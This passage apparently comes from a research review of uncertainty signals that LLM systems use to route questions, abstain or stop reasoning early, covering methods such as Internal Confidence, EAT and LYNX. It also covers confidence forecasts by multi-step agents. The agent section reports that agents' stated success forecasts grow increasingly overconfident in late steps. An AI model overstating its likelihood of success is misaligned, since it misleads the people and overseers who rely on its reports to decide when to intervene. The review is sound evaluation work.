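The same arithmetic applies when the cases go to a larger model. If that model corrects half of the 600 flagged errors and gets 5% of the 900 right answers wrong, it removes 300 errors and adds 45, so the overall error rate falls from 10% to about 7.5%. If it corrects only 20% of the errors and gets 10% of the right answers wrong, the rate falls only to 9.7%, even though the detector is the same. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) argues that accurately predicting an AI agent's failures doesn't by itself make an intervention effective.

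### Asking the model before it answers

The most direct trial of an internal signal for routing comes from Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their score, Internal Confidence, requires no training and no generated answer. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately, with "Yes" or "No" as the only permitted replies. The system then takes logit-lens readings at several layers and at the last few tokens of the prompt. Each reading gives a probability of "Yes", counting only those two words, and the score is a weighted average:

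Internal Confidence = Σₙ Σₗ uₙ · vₗ · P(Yes at token n, layer l),

where the weights u and v fall off with distance from the last token and the last layer. For a layer d steps before the last one, v is proportional to e^(−d²) at the setting the researchers used.

According to the published formula, the last layer gets 72% of the layer weight, the one before it 27%, and all earlier layers together about 1%. The token weights follow the same pattern, so the last two layers at the last two tokens get about 97% of the total weight. Internal Confidence is therefore mostly an average of neighbouring readings near the output. For Llama-8B on school mathematics, the best single reading came from layer 27, but a developer needs labelled questions to find such a layer.

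Chen and colleagues tested whether the score predicted which trivia, school science and school mathematics questions three models would get right. The table gives the average AUROCs.

| Model | Entropy of the prompt's tokens | "Yes" at the last layer and token | Plain average of all readings | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.8B | 0.579 | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
| Llama-8B | 0.587 | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
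| Qwen-14B | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

Combining readings helped the two larger models but not the smallest. Even the best average is low for a system that has to catch errors. The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. With Qwen-14B on the mathematics questions, it took 0.3 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.668. The probability of the full generated answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.685, but took 25.1 seconds. Semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.600. The slower methods spend part of their time writing an answer, which the system has to do anyway for the questions it answers itself.

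The researchers then used the score to route TriviaQA questions. In one test, Phi-3.8B answered from memory when the score was above a threshold and received web search results otherwise. In the other, low-scoring questions went to Llama-8B. In both tests, some thresholds reduced the number of searches or calls to the larger model without lowering accuracy.

These tests show that the routing can work, but they aren't good evidence for reading earlier layers. On this model and dataset, the "Yes" probability at the last layer and token had an AUROC of 0.649, against 0.647 for Internal Confidence, though Internal Confidence did slightly better on another ranking measure. An AUROC of 0.65 is only about as good as settling depth achieves at its median correlation with error.

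### Judging an answer from its first part

A system can also wait for part of the answer before deciding whether to escalate. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) propose a score called Logit Magnitude in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. For each token the model writes, they add up the positive values among its highest logits. They average the largest of these sums to get the uncertainty score, and stop once no new token has entered that set for a while.

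For example, suppose the system keeps the top two scores and stops after three tokens without a change. If the scores are 5, 9, 4, 8, 3, 6 and 2, the 8 replaces the 5 at the fourth token, and the next three tokens change nothing. The system stops after seven tokens with a score of 8.5.

Zhu and colleagues report that part of an answer is often enough to estimate uncertainty well, based on tests with two general question-answering datasets and one of medical records. They count high logits as a sign of unreliability, whereas low logits are the warning sign in the energy score used for unfamiliar inputs. As with other signals, whether high or low values indicate unreliability may depend on the model and the task.

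They also trained a small network to predict Logit Magnitude from the prompt alone, and in several settings it came close to the scores computed during generation. The network can be trained without an answer key, but because it learns to imitate Logit Magnitude, it will tend to repeat that score's mistakes.

### When to stop a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The layer at which the model settles on any one of those tokens is weak evidence about the final answer, since many are connecting words or repeated checks. Researchers therefore pause the reasoning at intervals and estimate what would happen if the model answered at that point. Most of these methods, like layerwise early exit, aim to save computation.

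Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning and measure the entropy of the next token. They do this after each paragraph and keep a running mean and variance:

new mean = 0.8 · old mean + 0.2 · entropy

new variance = 0.8 · old variance + 0.2 · (entropy − new mean)²

The reasoning stops when the variance falls below a threshold. This saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on two sets of competition mathematics problems without lowering accuracy.

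The rule tests whether the entropy is stable, not whether it is low. If a model stayed evenly divided between two answers, the variance would eventually fall below the threshold and the model would have to pick one. But when the model couldn't solve a graduate science question, the entropy often never settled and the model used its whole token budget. Wang and colleagues left these questions out of their main results on that dataset. They may be the most interesting ones for abstention, because a system could escalate any question whose entropy hasn't settled after a set number of tokens.

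Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, average the entropy of the tokens in the first stretch of reasoning, which can be up to 8,192 tokens long. If this average is below the average for correct answers, the model stops; otherwise it continues for up to three more stretches. They report saving 25% to 50% of computation with no loss of accuracy.

The researchers also report accuracy for the questions below the threshold, but they describe it as accuracy after all four stretches, so it doesn't show how well abstaining after the first stretch would work. For Qwen3-30B on graduate science questions, it was 92%, compared with 57% for all answers after the first stretch. Assuming normal distributions, their averages and standard deviations imply that only about 73% of the first answers below the threshold would be right. With Llama 3.3 70B, entropy was almost the same for right and wrong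 answers (0.242 and 0.255). The researchers suggest that the signal emerges from reinforcement learning, but a single model trained without it is weak evidence for that.

### A stopping rule that reads hidden vectors

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on vectors from two middle layers and the last one, whereas the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Sharma and Chopra use the model's final output. The detector runs whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To make the training data, the researchers cut the reasoning at each of these words, forced the model to answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. The detector therefore learns from whether answers are correct, unlike an exit classifier trained to match the full model.

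They trained one detector per model on mathematics problems and used it unchanged on five test sets. The table shows accuracy at a confidence setting of 90%, with the change in tokens in brackets.

| Test set | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, full | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, LYNX | QwQ-32B, full | QwQ-32B, LYNX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0% | 78.7% (−55%) | 95.2% | 92.7% (−33%) |
| MATH-500 | 68.0% | 75.8% (−47%) | 91.0% | 89.0% (−29%) |
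| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 60.0% (−42%) | 90.0% | 82.5% (−32%) |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% (−13%) | 70.0% | 63.3% (−24%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.5% | 41.0% (−21%) | 84.6% | 84.8% (−35%) |

The small model often did better when it stopped early. In the researchers' examples, stopping kept a model from abandoning a right answer or running out of space before giving one. The larger model lost 2 to 7.5 points on mathematics, although the two hardest sets have only 40 and 30 problems.

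Akgül and colleagues claim that their conformal threshold limits the share of early exits that are wrong, but the published formula doesn't do this because it sets the threshold using only the points where stopping would have been right. Suppose there are 100 such points and 100 where stopping would be wrong. At a setting of 90%, the formula lets the model stop at about 90 of the good points. If 60 of the bad ones also pass, 40% of the exits are wrong. Repeated checks add to the problem. If each of ten bad stopping points had an independent 5% chance of passing, the model would stop at one of them 40% of the time.

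More importantly for abstention, LYNX can't withhold an answer. On AIME 2024, its stopping rule saved tokens, but the small model still got 24 of 30 problems wrong, compared with 23 at full length. A system could use the same detector to escalate problems whose score never gets high enough, but the researchers didn't test this.

A trial that uses a hidden-state probe for routing should compare it with simpler signals. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict correctness, so a probe can score well without providing any information beyond these.

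*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) separates reasoning from abstention. The model reasons within a fixed budget, and a conformal rule then uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to release the answer. The rule limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, and it uses only the output of a single attempt.

### Stopping on questions without an answer

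If a question has no answer, stopping the reasoning saves tokens and gives the system a chance to abstain. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) decide when to stop by counting how often 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", appear in the model's reasoning. After every 250 tokens, they divide this count by the number of tokens so far. If the result exceeds a threshold, the reasoning stops and the system can decline or ask for the missing information.

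The threshold is set by running the model on ordinary, answerable questions and recording the highest value reached during each response. With 99 responses and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. Because the threshold is based on each response's maximum, the limit covers all the checks in a response together, even though each check is another chance to stop. The limit holds if future answerable questions resemble those used to set the threshold.

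The researchers compared this rule with a linear detector trained on the model's internal activations. They set both thresholds on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and tested them on other sets with answerable and unanswerable questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Test set | Answerable questions stopped, internal detector | Answerable questions stopped, phrases | Unanswerable questions stopped, internal detector | Unanswerable questions stopped, phrases |
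|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.0% | 4.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| UMWP | 2.6% | 6.6% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| MiP | 40.4% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 40.6% | 6.0% | 95.5% | 86.5% |

The two methods did about equally well on the first two sets. On the other two, which differ more from GSM8K, the internal detector wrongly stopped about 40% of answerable questions, and 31% on each set with DeepSeek-14B. A poor threshold doesn't fully explain this. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold strict enough to wrongly stop only 5.8% of Qwen's answerable MiP questions would catch about 60% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 82.7% for the phrases.

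How the researchers fitted the detector also mattered. When they restricted it to the single activation direction most closely related to answerability, it wrongly stopped 2.3% of DeepSeek-14B's answerable MMLU questions and caught 87.2% of the unanswerable ones. The phrase rule wrongly stopped 3.0% and caught 75.9%. So the activations contained a signal that worked on new questions, but the ordinary detector mixed it with patterns specific to its training data. On Qwen, the restricted detector still wrongly stopped 13% to 19% of answerable questions on the two harder sets.

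The phrase rule can detect only doubts that the model writes down. It also missed many UMWP questions because the responses often ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can make a mistake in an early step and then build on it. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores in up to 50 steps. They counted a step as a mistake if it moved the agent further from its goal. In the 201 runs of Qwen3.5-9B that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about 35% of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that step averaged 0.86. Only 10% of these runs succeeded.

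Multiplying the success rates of individual steps doesn't give the reliability of a whole run. For Qwen3.5-9B, this calculation predicted that 49% of runs would have no mistake in the first 20 steps, but 62% had none. Mistakes tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

At every step, the researchers also asked the agents how likely the whole task was to succeed. The table compares these forecasts with the success rate of the runs still going at that step. It includes HotpotQA, where the agents looked up articles to answer questions in at most six steps.

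| Task and model | Overall success rate | Forecast minus actual success, early steps | Forecast minus actual success, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

Overconfidence grew in all four cases, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. On ALFWorld, successful runs tended to finish early, so runs still going near the step limit mostly failed. The agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so escalating the runs with the lowest forecasts would have worked worse than escalating runs at random.

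Confidence measures work better once an agent has finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on research questions that often took dozens of web searches. The confidence an agent stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no single measure of stated confidence or token probability exceeded 0.60, and combining five measures didn't help.

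The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. Agents did so in 87% of runs on one benchmark. Low confidence halfway through a run may therefore relate to a lead that the agent later drops.

Confidence at the end of a run is a much better basis for choosing which runs to review than confidence at the halfway point. On average, 62% of runs failed, or 620 in every 1,000. Flagging runs with a final confidence below 90% catches about 470 of those failures, also flags about 65 successes, and lowers the failure rate among the remaining runs to about 32%. Flagging runs with confidence below 80% at the halfway point sends slightly more runs to review (about 565), but 54% of the remaining runs still fail.

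Li and colleagues then tested two interventions. In one, the agent paused to reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. In the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy than pausing with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

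This advice may not suit every kind of agent. On command-line tasks, stated confidence already had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. The researchers suggest that these agents change direction less often because their commands alter files, which makes early steps harder to undo. Waiting until the end could also allow a wrong command to delete something. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an alternative in which a small model proposes each action and a larger model takes over only the steps where the small one is uncertain.

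Lin and colleagues used only output signals, as did Li and colleagues, so hidden vectors might still reveal a failing run earlier. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a way to test this, which fits detectors to vectors from four layers after an agent's 1st, 3rd, 5th and 10th turns and compares successful and failed runs of the same task. Without that comparison, a detector could score well just by recognising hard tasks, which helps in deciding where to send a task at the start but not when to interrupt a run.

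### Who can compute the signal

Internal signals require access to a model's intermediate vectors. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its vectors, but only the provider can read a closed model's vectors, unless it shares them or a score computed from them. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) notes that customers can use the leading commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, only through interfaces that reveal no internal representations.

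Customers of closed models have to use other signals. The system in that paper compares several outputs and passes the question to a larger model if their meanings differ. Xie and colleagues' phrase rule works wherever the reasoning is visible. Wang and colleagues used a local model with 4 billion parameters to read Claude 3.7's reasoning and decide when to stop it, and this worked on the problems they showed. But the entropy then comes from the smaller model, and it may be low even when the larger model is uncertain.

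A provider could compute an internal score and return it with each answer. The customer would still need their own labelled cases to set a threshold, and would have to recheck that threshold whenever the provider updated the model.
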